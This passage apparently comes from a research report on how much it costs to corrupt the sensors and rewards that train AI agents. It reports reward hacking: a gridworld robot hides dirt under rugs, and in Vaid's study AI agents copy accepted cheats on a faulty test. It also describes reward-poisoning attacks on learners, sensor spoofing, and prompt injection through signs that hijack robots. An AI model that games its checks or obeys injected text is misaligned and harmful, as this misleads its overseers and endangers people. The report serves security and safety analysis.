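A smaller experiment, also simulated, comes closer to a physical sensor. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) put a robot on a floor of 25 squares with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time or cover it with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, to a maximum of 24, so a covered square counts the same as a clean one.

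Covering a patch takes one action, but the robot has to walk to the bin to deliver dirt. The robot trained on the sensor alone reached a reading of 23 and delivered nothing. Osei then trained another robot with a penalty of 2 for each patch it covered, and the same penalty if it ended the episode still carrying dirt. Covering a patch raises the reading by only 1, so each covered patch meant a net loss of 1. This robot also reached a reading of 23, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. It was still holding a third at the end.

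The penalty alone doesn't account for the second robot's better results, because that robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, later experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's deliveries fell back toward the level of the unpenalised robot. Osei compares a single final run of each robot on one floor plan.

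As in Metoyer's experiment, the penalty relies on information the sensor lacks. The simulator tracks when the robot lays down a rug. If a real installation had a second camera that could detect this, the owner could use it to correct the count.

### How much an outsider has to falsify

Like any other attacker, an outsider who falsifies an agent's rewards has to pay for equipment and access and take on risk. How much the outsider has to falsify depends on the learning algorithm. The clearest results concern the multi-armed bandit, a simplified problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average payoffs. A news site choosing which article to show faces this problem, as does a clinic comparing treatments. Good algorithms soon choose the best option most of the time, so their total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, *T*.

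*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) proves that an outsider who can alter the rewards can make two popular algorithms choose a particular inferior option in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The learner's loss then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, *T*, while the total size of the changes to the rewards needs to grow only in proportion to log *T*. Going from a thousand rounds to a million multiplies the loss by a thousand but only doubles the total change needed. The outsider rarely needs to falsify a reward because an efficient learner soon stops trying options that look poor.

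Zuo's *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) lowered the total falsification to about √(log *T*) for one of the two algorithms and proved the first lower bound on how much an outsider needs. Such a bound is possible because, in the mathematical model, an outsider can interfere only by changing a number.

These totals are in units of reward and leave out the effort of gaining access, because the model assumes that the outsider already sees every choice and can change every reward. The bandit results suggest that the amount of falsification can stay small even over a long training run, so in a real installation most of the protection has to come from the difficulty of gaining that access. The results also show that large amounts of data offer limited protection, because a small amount of deliberate falsification can decide what an agent learns, even though a few random errors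 among thousands of readings may hardly affect it.

Majadas, García and Fernández (2021), in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, measured an outsider's cost as the number of rewards it falsified. They used simulated mazes where the agent earned a reward only on reaching a goal. Agents that explored little withstood falsification better than agents that explored a lot, and some of them partly recovered. When the outsider falsified more than about 40 percent of the rewards, all the agents lost what they had learned.

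Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit that favours the defender. They study Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, and an outsider who always falsifies the reward for a given state and action in the same way. The learned values then shift by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the size of the falsification. If the values have to move by a distance *d* before the agent adopts the behaviour the outsider wants, the falsification must be at least

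(1 − γ)*d*.

With γ = 0.9 and *d* = 2, this limit is 0.2. An outsider who can shift rewards by only 0.1 will never succeed, however long training lasts. With γ = 0.99 the limit falls to 0.02, so the guarantee is weaker for agents that look further ahead. The guarantee also applies to one target behaviour at a time. If two actions are almost equally good, *d* is close to zero and a tiny falsification can make the agent switch between them, though the switch may do little harm.

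*Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) also presents a learning algorithm that withstands an outsider who changes the learner's choices and leaves its rewards alone. The algorithm must be given in advance an upper limit *A* on the total cost of the attack. Over *T* rounds, the learner's loss then grows no faster than the larger of log *T* and *A*. With *A* = 50, the loss stays on the order of 50 for any realistic number of rounds, while an unprotected learner's loss would keep growing in proportion to *T*.

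An engineer has to supply *A*, just as they would have to supply the number of corrupt states in Everitt and colleagues' model. If each unit of interference costs an attacker $100 and nobody is likely to spend more than $5,000, the engineer could set *A* to 50. If a unit turns out to cost only $10, the same attacker can afford 500 units and the guarantee no longer holds. Robust learning can limit the damage from a given amount of corruption, but estimating that amount requires knowing how hard the installation is to corrupt.

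### Whether a price carries over to another agent

A measurement of how much reward one agent loses by tampering may be too high or too low for a more capable one. A robot that places 10 parcels an hour and needs 30 minutes to cover the camera loses five points. A better robot that places 60 an hour and needs two minutes loses two, but if it still needed 30 minutes, it would lose 30. The loss rises or falls depending on whether the agent improves faster at its job or at tampering.

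Everitt and colleagues expect agents that get better at earning reward to also get better at exploiting corruption. Metoyer cites Pan and colleagues, who found that more capable agents exploit badly specified rewards more, sometimes with sudden jumps. Metoyer's own results are less discouraging, since a perfect agent would have used the free reset and still reached the goal every time. A stronger learner might have done the same, which would satisfy a designer who only wants the agent to reach the goal. It would not help someone who relies on the same readings to monitor the agent, because the perfect agent still tampers with them.

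What an agent must give up to tamper can also change while the agent stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

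Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped but did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. In networks of 256 agents where no submission was marked as accepted, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

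Vaid offers two explanations for the copying, and each involves a different part of the cost of tampering. Agents may take the word "accepted" as permission, which lowers the penalty they expect. The record also contains working code, which saves them the effort of finding a method. When Vaid kept the cheat the same but added a line reporting that an audit had reversed its acceptance, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96 to 68 percent, which supports the first explanation. Most still copied it, which suggests that the method mattered as well.

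The timing of a warning mattered a lot. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test before anyone had marked the cheat as accepted, 20 percent of agents cheated. When the same warning came after the cheat had been accepted, 82 percent did. Agents that had seen a cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record, where 70 percent of them cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen none. This effect mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

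The models differed widely. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent in gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent in gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. A figure measured on one model therefore does not reliably predict another model's behavior, even when both have the same opportunity to cheat.

All of Vaid's experiments used digital tasks without sensors. A few lines of code work equally well for every agent that copies them, but a trick with a camera could spread more slowly because it may depend on a robot's reach or the camera's position. However, robots that pool their experience for training don't need to watch each other to learn the trick, because one robot's false reading goes into the training of all of them. If one robot in a fleet of 100 finds the trick by chance, the other 99 may learn it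 without searching for it themselves.

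## How such a cost can be estimated

Several industries already measure how well products resist tampering. Laboratories time attacks on safes, certifiers score attacks on chips and payment terminals, specialists try to defeat security seals, and software companies pay outsiders to report flaws. These methods suit safes and software better than sensors such as cameras and thermometers, but each measures part of the cost of an attack.

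### Timing a break-in

The simplest way to measure a safe's resistance is to time people attacking it. In the United States, safes rated under the standard UL 687 carry labels such as TL-15 and TL-30. According to the retailer Safe & Vault Store, the number is how many minutes of net working time the safe must withstand an attack with tools. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* defines entry as opening the door or making a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face. A real break-in usually takes much longer than the rated time, because the rating counts only working time.

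According to UL (2009), the TL-15 and TL-30 tests cover only the door and front face, while the TL-15X6 and TL-30X6 tests also cover the body. The owner of a freestanding TL-30 safe therefore can't tell from the label how well its back resists attack.

The European standard EN 1143-1 comes closer to a price. Its 2012 text, which Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces, gives every tool two numbers. The coefficient reflects noise, smoke and anything else that makes detection more likely. The basic value reflects the trouble of obtaining, carrying and operating the tool, including the knowledge it takes. The safe's resistance to one attack is

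*V* = *c* × *t* + *B*,

where *t* is the total minutes of tool use, *c* is the highest coefficient among the tools and *B* is the sum of their basic values. The answer is in resistance units. One unit is a minute's work with a tool whose coefficient is 1 and whose basic value is 0.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers need 12 minutes to gain complete access to a safe, using a tool whose coefficient is 5 and whose basic value is 10. The safe scores 12 × 5 + 10 = 70 units. Grade I requires 50 units for complete access and grade II requires 80, so this safe can reach only grade I. The requirement for complete access rises from 30 units at grade 0 to 1,350 at grade X. For partial access, which means an opening about 12 centimetres across, it rises from 30 to 900.

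The formula accounts for an attacker's labour through time, the risk of getting caught through the coefficient, and equipment and skill through the basic value, but it leaves out access. The testers start beside the safe with its technical documentation, and choose the attack they expect to give the lowest score. However, they may not pick or manipulate the lock, and only two people may work on the safe at once. Real burglaries are likely to take considerably longer than the tests, according to the standard. But a burglar who buys the code from an employee needs hardly any time.

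BSI's *Secure storage units* (2019) describes the 2019 edition, which still grades safes by resistance units. Another revision is under way, and DIN's *Secure storage units* (2026) invited comments on the draft until the end of October 2026.

A timed test would work well for the locked cabinet that holds a sensor's electronics but badly for the sensing part, since a thermometer has to touch the air and a camera needs a clear view. Delaying an attacker also helps only if somebody responds. Half an hour of resistance protects a cabinet that a guard passes every 20 minutes, but not one on a remote pipeline that a technician visits twice a year.

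### Scoring an attack

The Common Criteria are international rules for certifying the security of computer products. Evaluators who find a way to break a product score it for attack potential, using five factors. The main values in Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluators' manual, are these:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 4 for a month, 10 for three months, 19 for more than six months |
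| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if critical |
| Opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several kinds of bespoke |

A total of up to 9 points means an attacker with basic potential could succeed. A total of 10 to 13 means the attacker needs enhanced-basic potential, 14 to 19 moderate, 20 to 24 high, and 25 or more beyond high.

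A hypothetical attack on a sensor requires a month, an expert, restricted documents, moderate access and specialised equipment. It scores 4 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 21, which is high. If the attacker owns the site and can work on the sensor unobserved for as long as necessary, the four points for access no longer apply and the score falls to 17, which is moderate.

Scores like these let evaluators compare attacks that nobody has priced, but they don't convert easily into money. Evaluators add the points for time and expertise, whereas the cost of labor is time multiplied by the wage. Using an expert instead of a layman therefore adds six points whether the job takes a day or half a year, although the difference in pay could be a few hundred dollars or tens of thousands. The time scale also stops at six months, so seven months and seven years score the same. The manual states that its values are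 "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. It leaves the attacker's motivation out of the points because the value of a target is subjective.

Certifiers of smartcards use a variant that scores an attack twice, once for developing it and once for repeating it on another card. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) compares the two systems for an industry body that sets standards for secure chips. The two scores correspond to the fixed cost *F* and the cost per use *m* from the earlier section on what the cost means. Separating them matters because an attack that takes a year to develop and a minute to repeat is a much bigger problem for an owner of 10,000 identical meters than its combined score would suggest.

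O'Donoghue also groups equipment into price bands, with standard equipment below €10,000 and bespoke equipment above €200,000. These bands may suit a chip laboratory, but they put a €20 household appliance and a €9,000 instrument in the same band, and for many sensors that difference could be most of the cost of an attack. O'Donoghue also complains that people apply smartcard scoring to products it was never meant for, because few accepted alternatives exist. Smartcards are hard to update and often share secret keys, while connected devices get regular patches and face mostly remote attacks. The European Union's certification scheme has separate guidance for larger hardware, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), which is probably a better starting point for a metering cabinet.

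Payment terminals show what a buyer can do with such scores. The card industry sets a minimum for each part of the terminal before testing starts. PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022) contained these thresholds, among others:

| What the attacker is after | Minimum total | Minimum for carrying out the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keys that protect PINs, by penetrating the device | 35 | 15 |
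| PINs typed on the keypad | 26 | 13 |
| Data in the chip card reader | 20 | 10 |
| Data from magnetic stripes or contactless cards | 16 | 8 |

The second column stops a manufacturer from relying on the difficulty of the first attack. If an attack on a keypad scores 20 for discovery and 6 for execution, it reaches the total of 26, but the keypad still fails because the execution score is too low. The Council uses its own scoring table, so its 26 points are not comparable with 26 under the Common Criteria. The thresholds come from version 6.1. *Just Published* (Malone, 2025) announced version 7.0, with 59 changed requirements.

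The Council accepts that enough time and effort will defeat virtually any physical barrier, so it judges whether an attack is hard enough given what the part protects. A company that rewards an AI agent based on a power meter's readings could likewise require more points for that meter than for one that only feeds a dashboard.

### Letting specialists try

Many electricity meters carry a seal, often a loop of wire or plastic that somebody has to break to open the case. The seal is supposed to record entry rather than prevent it, as Johnston (2006) explains in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*. Defeating one therefore means getting inside without leaving a sign.

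Roger Johnston led a team that spent many years working out how to defeat tamper-indicating seals, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia report that the team learned to defeat all 94 seals it studied, most of them in widespread use. A Los Alamos press release (1997) counts 132 successful entries on those seals, so some were defeated more than once. By 2010, according to Johnston's slides for the security conference ShmooCon, the team had studied 244 designs. The most expensive seal cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. More than half of the designs were used for critical applications, and 19 percent played a role in nuclear safeguards.

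When every seal fails, the useful result is how much effort each one took to defeat. Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* gives times for one well-practised person working alone with low-tech methods. These times measure how long an intruder has to stand at the meter, which largely determines the risk of being seen. They leave out the hours spent inventing and rehearsing the attack, so in the terms used above they are part of *m* and include none of *F*.

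The seal studies also give a reason not to let manufacturers estimate the cost themselves. In *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, Johnston (2006) finds that makers, vendors and users typically overestimate how difficult their seals are to defeat, often greatly. Someone who fills in the Common Criteria table for their own sensor would probably make the same mistake. A specialist whose job is to defeat the sensor has less reason to overestimate the difficulty.

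### Raising a reward until somebody claims it

Stuart Schechter proposed a different approach for software in *How to Buy Better Testing* (2002). A company offers a small reward for the first report of a flaw and raises the reward until somebody claims it. If nobody reports anything at $5,000 and a report arrives at $8,000, the price of finding a flaw is probably between the two. The company doesn't have to guess wages or hours, because the people who do the work decide when the reward is worth their time. They could wait for a larger reward, but then somebody else may report the flaw first.

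Most companies that pay for reports of flaws, a practice known as a bug bounty, publish a fixed price list. In October 2025, Apple raised its top award to $2 million, for chains of flaws comparable to those that commercial spyware uses. What Apple is willing to pay may be far more or far less than the work costs. The award is the same whether the finder needed an afternoon or a year. An award provides some evidence of difficulty only if it has gone unclaimed for a long time while people able to claim it knew about it.

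The reward also leaves out some of an attacker's costs. Someone who reports a flaw doesn't have to break into a site or risk prosecution, so an estimate has to add both. The owner of a sensor would also have to lend out a spare, since inviting strangers to interfere with a working weather station would be unwise. Participants would then examine the instrument but not its surroundings. Under the usual rules, someone who could mislead the real sensor by changing the conditions it measures would have nothing to report.

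### An estimate with invented figures

None of these methods gives the full cost, but an assessor can combine them. As an example with invented figures, suppose a factory trains a control agent on readings from a flow meter, and the owner wants to know what an outsider would have to spend to make the meter read 20 percent low for a week. Specialists find one way to do it and estimate that it would take 80 to 300 hours of desk work, such as studying documents and writing software, and 10 to 20 hours on site, all at $100 to $150 an hour. The outsider would have a 5 to 20 percent chance of being caught, and being caught would cost $50,000.

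| Part of the bill | Low | High | Low, cheap desk work | High, cheap desk work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk work | $8,000 | $45,000 | $800 | $4,500 |
| Work on site | $1,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Equipment | $500 | $5,000 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Expected penalty | $2,500 | $10,000 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Total | $12,000 | $63,000 | $4,800 | $22,500 |

The first two columns give a range of $12,000 to $63,000. The range is wide because it is calculated as if every guess were wrong in the same direction. The owner should still plan around the low end, since attackers who can do the job cheaply are the ones most likely to try.

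In the last two columns, desk work costs a tenth as much. The total falls by only 60 to 64 percent because the other costs stay the same. The expected penalty's share of the total grows from less than a quarter to roughly half. An owner who wants to restore the old cost would therefore get more from doubling the chance of catching an intruder than from making the meter's software harder to understand.

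The effect shrinks if the attacker has many targets. If the outsider can reuse the desk work and equipment on ten identical meters, each false reading costs $4,350 to $18,000 before the price of desk work falls and $3,630 to $13,950 afterwards, only about a fifth less. Cheap expertise thus matters most for unusual installations, which used to be safer because nobody would spend weeks studying a single meter.

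### Which attackers could afford it

A dollar range is easier to use when the owner can tell who has that much to spend. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND on preventing the theft of AI models, offers a template. It sorts attackers into five tiers by the size of operation they can mount.

| Tier | People and time | Budget for the operation |
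|---|---|---|
| 1 | One capable person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | One capable person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals for several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A hundred specialists for a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | A thousand leading specialists for years | Up to $1 billion |

An estimate of $12,000 puts the cost of corrupting the flow meter just above the second tier's budget, while an estimate of $4,800 for the same meter puts it well within that budget. The tiers date from 2024, and the same budget now buys more because better tools let a person do more in several weeks.

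The tiers need two corrections when applied to sensors. They describe attackers who mostly start outside the organisation, so they understate what a site owner or the agent itself can do on a small budget. They also don't account for attackers who work for free. A skilled hobbyist who enjoys the 90 hours of work in the low estimate needs only $500 in cash, which falls in the first tier, and may not think much about the penalty.

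### Attacks that nobody tried

A failed attack proves little about attacks the testers never tried, and certification has the same weakness. Common Criteria evaluators who test a product against attackers of moderate attack potential aren't expected to look for attacks that require more. FMV, the Swedish defence agency whose certification body applies these rules, notes that evaluators typically won't recognise flaws that take very high attack potential to exploit.

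An estimate of the minimum cost can leave out expensive attacks, but it will be too high if it misses the cheapest one. A well-equipped laboratory can easily miss it by concentrating on sophisticated methods, and repeating the same attacks won't reveal it. In *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026), none of 120 scripted attacks succeeded against a fully locked software test. This puts the success rate of the two methods tried between 0 and 3 percent, but it doesn't show whether other methods would work.

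Failed attacks can't prove that no cheap attack exists, but some failures are better evidence than others. If ten teams with different backgrounds each choose their own approach and fail after spending $5,000, that is stronger evidence against a cheap attack than one team failing with a fixed script. Schechter's rising reward has an advantage here because the company doesn't have to think of the attacks itself. A test record should at least give the hours spent, the access the testers had at the start and the approaches they tried, so that a reader can tell whether the sensor withstood a month of work or only an afternoon.

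### When expertise gets cheaper

An estimate can also go out of date because AI makes expertise cheaper. The certifiers have started to discuss this. In May 2026, O'Donoghue's slides listed "Agentic AI" as a new topic among the factors in how long it takes to find a flaw and build an attack, but gave no number of points to deduct.

The existing table shows how much AI help could lower the cost of an attack. The hypothetical attack that scored 21 needed an expert for a month. If an AI system lets a proficient person do it in a week, the score for time falls from 4 to 1 and the score for expertise from 6 to 3. The total is then 15, so the attack's rating drops from high to moderate even though the sensor hasn't changed. The manual already recognises a similar effect from freely distributed tools, which can let people with little expertise carry out an attack.

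The cost of an attack may fall most after somebody has found a method. Agents in Vaid's experiments copied one another, which fits the idea that an attack with a high *F* stays expensive only until someone shares it, but those agents worked on programming tasks, not physical instruments.

AI lowers the cost of an attacker's desk work, such as reading manuals, analysing software and planning, much more than the cost of physical access. Someone still has to get to the meter, spend time there and risk being caught, unless the attacker can reach it over a network or the agent is a robot that already works beside it. Estimates that consist mainly of specialist hours will therefore go out of date fastest, and should be recalculated whenever a much stronger model appears. The payment industry already puts time limits on its approvals. Under version 6 of its requirements, approval of a terminal's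 firmware expires after three years, and the Council promises to review the point thresholds as attacks evolve. Three years is probably too long for an estimate that depends mostly on the price of expertise.

Cheaper expertise also helps the people who test sensors. At the invented rates above, $8,000 bought 80 hours of specialist desk work. At a tenth of the price, it would buy 800. The owner could spend the extra hours on approaches the first team had no time to consider, though testing them on the real meter would still cost as much as before.

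## What has been published about the cost of fooling sensors

Most published prices for fooling a sensor cover the equipment but not the expert work. They come from security researchers, who want to show that an attack is possible and have little reason to record their hours. Criminal and regulatory cases provide more information about what else an attack involves, such as access and punishment, because the people in them tampered with working instruments for gain.

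### Older attacks and later repairs

Between 2015 and 2020, researchers published several attacks that needed very little equipment. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017) gave voice assistants inaudible commands using less than $3 of hardware added to a phone. In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) played sound from a $5 speaker at a Fitbit fitness tracker, which counted steps nobody had taken. They could control the output of more than half of the 20 motion-sensor models they tested. Byrnes's paint shaker example used a step count as the reward, and this attack raised a step count without moving the tracker.

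Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*, built a portable device for about $223 that gave a car's navigation system false positions. In a driving simulator, 38 of 40 people followed the false directions to the wrong place. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have offered a free service that lets a receiver check where a navigation message came from, but only if the receiver is designed to use it.

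Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. In 2015 the security researcher Jonathan Petit used equipment that cost about $60 to make a lidar register objects that were not there. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024) tested nine lidars in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* and found that newer models vary the timing of their pulses, which makes it much harder to place a false object at a chosen spot. A cruder attack could still hide real objects from some of them.

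The security company McAfee reported in 2020 that a short strip of tape on a 35 mph sign led the camera in a 2016 Tesla to read it as 85 mph. A newer camera from the same supplier read the sign correctly, but this did not protect cars already on the road with the older camera. The cost of corrupting a sensor can therefore differ between units from the same maker.

### A tag that changes a robot's grip

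In *PhantomTac*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied touch sensors that contain a magnet in soft material. Pressing the material moves the magnet, and chips underneath convert the change in the magnetic field into a force reading. The sensor can't fully separate its own magnet's field from a nearby magnet's, so a thin magnetic tag under an ordinary label can change the reading when a robot touches the labelled object.

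In one test, a robot arm lifted a small carton and used the sensor's force readings to adjust its grip. Without a tag, the arm succeeded in all 20 trials. One kind of tag made the sensor report enough force before the gripper had a firm hold, so the arm dropped the carton. Another made the sensor report too little force, so the arm crushed the carton. The attack succeeded in more than 95 percent of trials even when the gripper was slightly out of position. In a second test, a humanoid robot pushed over a vase that it should have touched lightly.

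Zhang and colleagues give no price for the attack. The sensor costs about $29, and an attacker who wants to inject a particular force would probably buy one to study how it responds. That work is part of the fixed cost *F*, and each additional tag adds little. The attacker needs brief access to the object or its packaging, but not to the robot, and can be far away when the robot picks the object up. This lowers both the cost of access and the expected penalty.

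The experiments also show that a sensor's reliability is a poor guide to its resistance to tampering. Everyday electronics such as earbuds and speakers had no lasting effect on a sensor made by PaXini, while a sensor made by its competitor XELA gave errors 5.8 to 7.7 times as large. But a small magnet caused false readings in both. Zhang and colleagues propose comparing the touch reading with other signals from the robot, such as the current drawn by the gripper's motor. If the sensor indicates a strong grip while the motor is hardly working, the reading is probably false.

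### Robots with blurred cameras

*Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026) describes RoboSpoof, a set of tests by Robocurve in which five AI models took turns controlling a real robot with two arms and three cameras. The models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. Each model received five tasks that it should have refused, such as pouring water into a toaster.

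The models attempted the dangerous task in 81 of 300 trials with clear images, and in 263 of 300 when Robocurve blurred every frame. They attempted it in 291 of 300 when Robocurve left the real objects in place but replaced the dangerous ones on screen with harmless ones, such as a saucepan instead of the toaster.

The replaced images led to only 28 more attempts than the blur, although they would probably cost an attacker far more. The attacker has to get into the image stream and alter it convincingly, whereas a dirty lens or bad lighting can degrade a picture at no cost. Robocurve blurred the frames itself, so the tests don't show how much dirt would have the same effect.

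With the blur, Gemini 4 Argon attempted the task in 45 percent of trials, compared with 97 to 100 percent for the other four. With replaced images, it attempted the task in 85 percent. Robocurve recommends that robots stop when they can't see well enough. This would prevent many dangerous attempts, but it would also let anyone stop the robot by smearing a lens.

These figures count attempts, not injuries. The bottles and cups were empty, the electrical socket had no power, and a separate AI model judged what the robot had tried to do. Robocurve did not check where the objects ended up.

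Degrading an image doesn't always work so well. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) tested a system that plans its actions by predicting what its camera will show. Small, carefully chosen changes to the images cut its success rate from 86 to 30 percent in one task, while random noise did no harm. In another task the false images fooled the system just as well, but a false picture of the goal lowered success only from 81 to 62 percent, because the result depended less on the falsified quantity. A check for unexpected images reliably caught a single altered frame but missed about half of the camera attacks whose false frames were consistent with each other.

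An attacker may also be able to change the scene rather than the image. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that repeated black-and-white stripes can make depth-sensing software misjudge the distance to an obstacle. OpenAI drew lines in a scene to help human evaluators judge depth, so patterns that help people may need separate testing with software.

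### Instructions on a sign

AI models that control robots can read text and may treat it as an instruction. UC Santa Cruz's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026) describes a study called CHAI, in which a group led by Alvaro Cardenas and Cihang Xie placed misleading text on signs and other objects in view of a robot's camera. The attacks succeeded in up to 95.5 percent of cases for drones tracking an object, 81.8 percent for driverless cars and 68.1 percent for drones choosing where to land. Most tests used simulations or recorded images, but the group also misled a small robotic car.

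The camera works properly in such an attack and the sign is really there, so a better camera would not help. A printed sign costs next to nothing. Finding words that work costs more, and the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs*, describes a systematic search for them. Once someone has found the words, anyone can print them again.

CHAI tested GPT-4o and InternVL, which are old models by late-2026 standards. *LEASH* (Huang, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 105 simulated and physical robot tasks in five categories, one of which covers injection attacks. These models generally had high rates of harm across the benchmark, so unsafe robot control isn't limited to older models, but the rates don't isolate the effect of misleading text. Huang's safeguard reviews the task, each action and each irreversible step before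 the robot proceeds. It reduced harm for all six models and added little time.

### Prices, effects and responses

The table gives the published cost of each attack. A price here covers equipment only.

| Sensor and study | Year | Reported cost | Effect | Test conditions | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, Petit | 2015 | $60 | False objects appeared | Laboratory | Not stated; newer designs resist better |
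| Microphone, *DolphinAttack* | 2017 | Under $3, plus a phone | Assistants obeyed inaudible commands | Researchers' own devices | Not stated |
| Motion sensor, Trippel and colleagues | 2017 | $5 | Tracker counted false steps | Laboratory | Not stated; US government issued an alert |
| Satellite positioning, Zeng and colleagues | 2018 | $223 | 38 of 40 people followed false directions | Driving simulator, with separate road tests | Not stated |
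| Camera, McAfee | 2020 | Not stated | Car misread a speed limit | Real cars | Newer camera read the sign correctly |
| Camera and text, UC Santa Cruz | 2026 | Not stated | Vehicles and drones followed misleading text | Simulation and a small robotic car | Not stated |
| Touch sensor, Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | Not stated | Robot dropped or crushed a carton | Laboratory, real robots | Not stated |
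| Camera, RoboSpoof (Antipov) | 2026 | Not stated | Dangerous attempts rose from 27 to 88 percent with blur | Real robot, harmless props | Not stated |

### Tampering for pay or to meet a legal duty

Outside the laboratory, attackers have often been people whose income or legal obligations depended on the sensor's reading. The temperature jumps at the Paris airport may be another example, but nobody has established who caused them.

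In Xi'an, China, environmental officials tampered with the air-quality stations that measured their own district's performance. China's Supreme People's Court later published the main case as guidance for other courts. An official kept a key to a station while helping to move it and memorised the password to its computer. For about a month in early 2016, he and others repeatedly obstructed the air sampler, which lowered the pollution readings. The national monitoring centre noticed during a routine review that the figures were too low. By then the false readings had gone into the data used to rank 74 Chinese cities.

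In 2017 a Xi'an court sentenced seven people, including two from a second station, to between 15 and 22 months in prison. The materials cost almost nothing and the officials already had access, so nearly the whole cost of corrupting these stations was the expected penalty. An outsider would also have had to get past a locked door. The officials' superior had told them to bring the pollution figures down, which probably made punishment seem less likely.

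Puerto Rico's electricity meters are a rare case in which tampering has a published market price. In 2012, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported on an FBI bulletin about meters altered to record less electricity than customers used. The FBI believed that former employees of the meter's manufacturer and employees of the utility were altering the meters and training others to do it. They charged $300 to $1,000 for a household meter and about $3,000 for a commercial one. The equipment for one method cost about $400 and could be reused on many meters.

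Altered meters typically cut a bill by 50 to 75 percent. A hypothetical household with a $150 monthly bill would save $75 to $112 a month and recover even a $1,000 fee in nine to thirteen months. The utility's spot check found that about a tenth of the meters had been altered, and the FBI put the possible loss at up to $400 million a year. Customers bought a lasting false reading without learning how to produce one, so the fee covers the seller's labour, skill and access, and some of the seller's risk. In addition to the fee, customers risk prosecution. In England and Wales, for instance, the maximum sentence for stealing electricity is five years.

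In the best-known vehicle emissions case, Volkswagen's diesel software recognised when a car was undergoing an official test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. The test instruments correctly measured the exhaust, but it was unlike the exhaust on the road, and road measurements eventually exposed the difference. The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties over about 590,000 vehicles, or roughly $7,300 each. Buying back and repairing cars cost it a good deal more.

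Owners also tamper with emission controls. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2020 that people had disabled them on more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks in about a decade, some 15 percent of the trucks originally certified with emission controls. Volkswagen's penalty is a poor guide to what such an owner should expect to pay, since checking half a million separate trucks is much harder than prosecuting one company.

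### Why a $3 attack may not be the cheapest

Fooling a microphone cost $3 and altering an electricity meter cost up to $1,000, but these prices don't show that the microphone is easier to corrupt. The $3 covered only parts, because the researchers used their own skill and attacked devices in their possession. The meter price included the labor of altering an installed meter successfully. If the researchers had charged $100 an hour for 100 hours of work, their first success would have cost $10,003.

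Another difference is that a voice assistant has to accept a false command only once, while a meter has to under-report for months without arousing suspicion.

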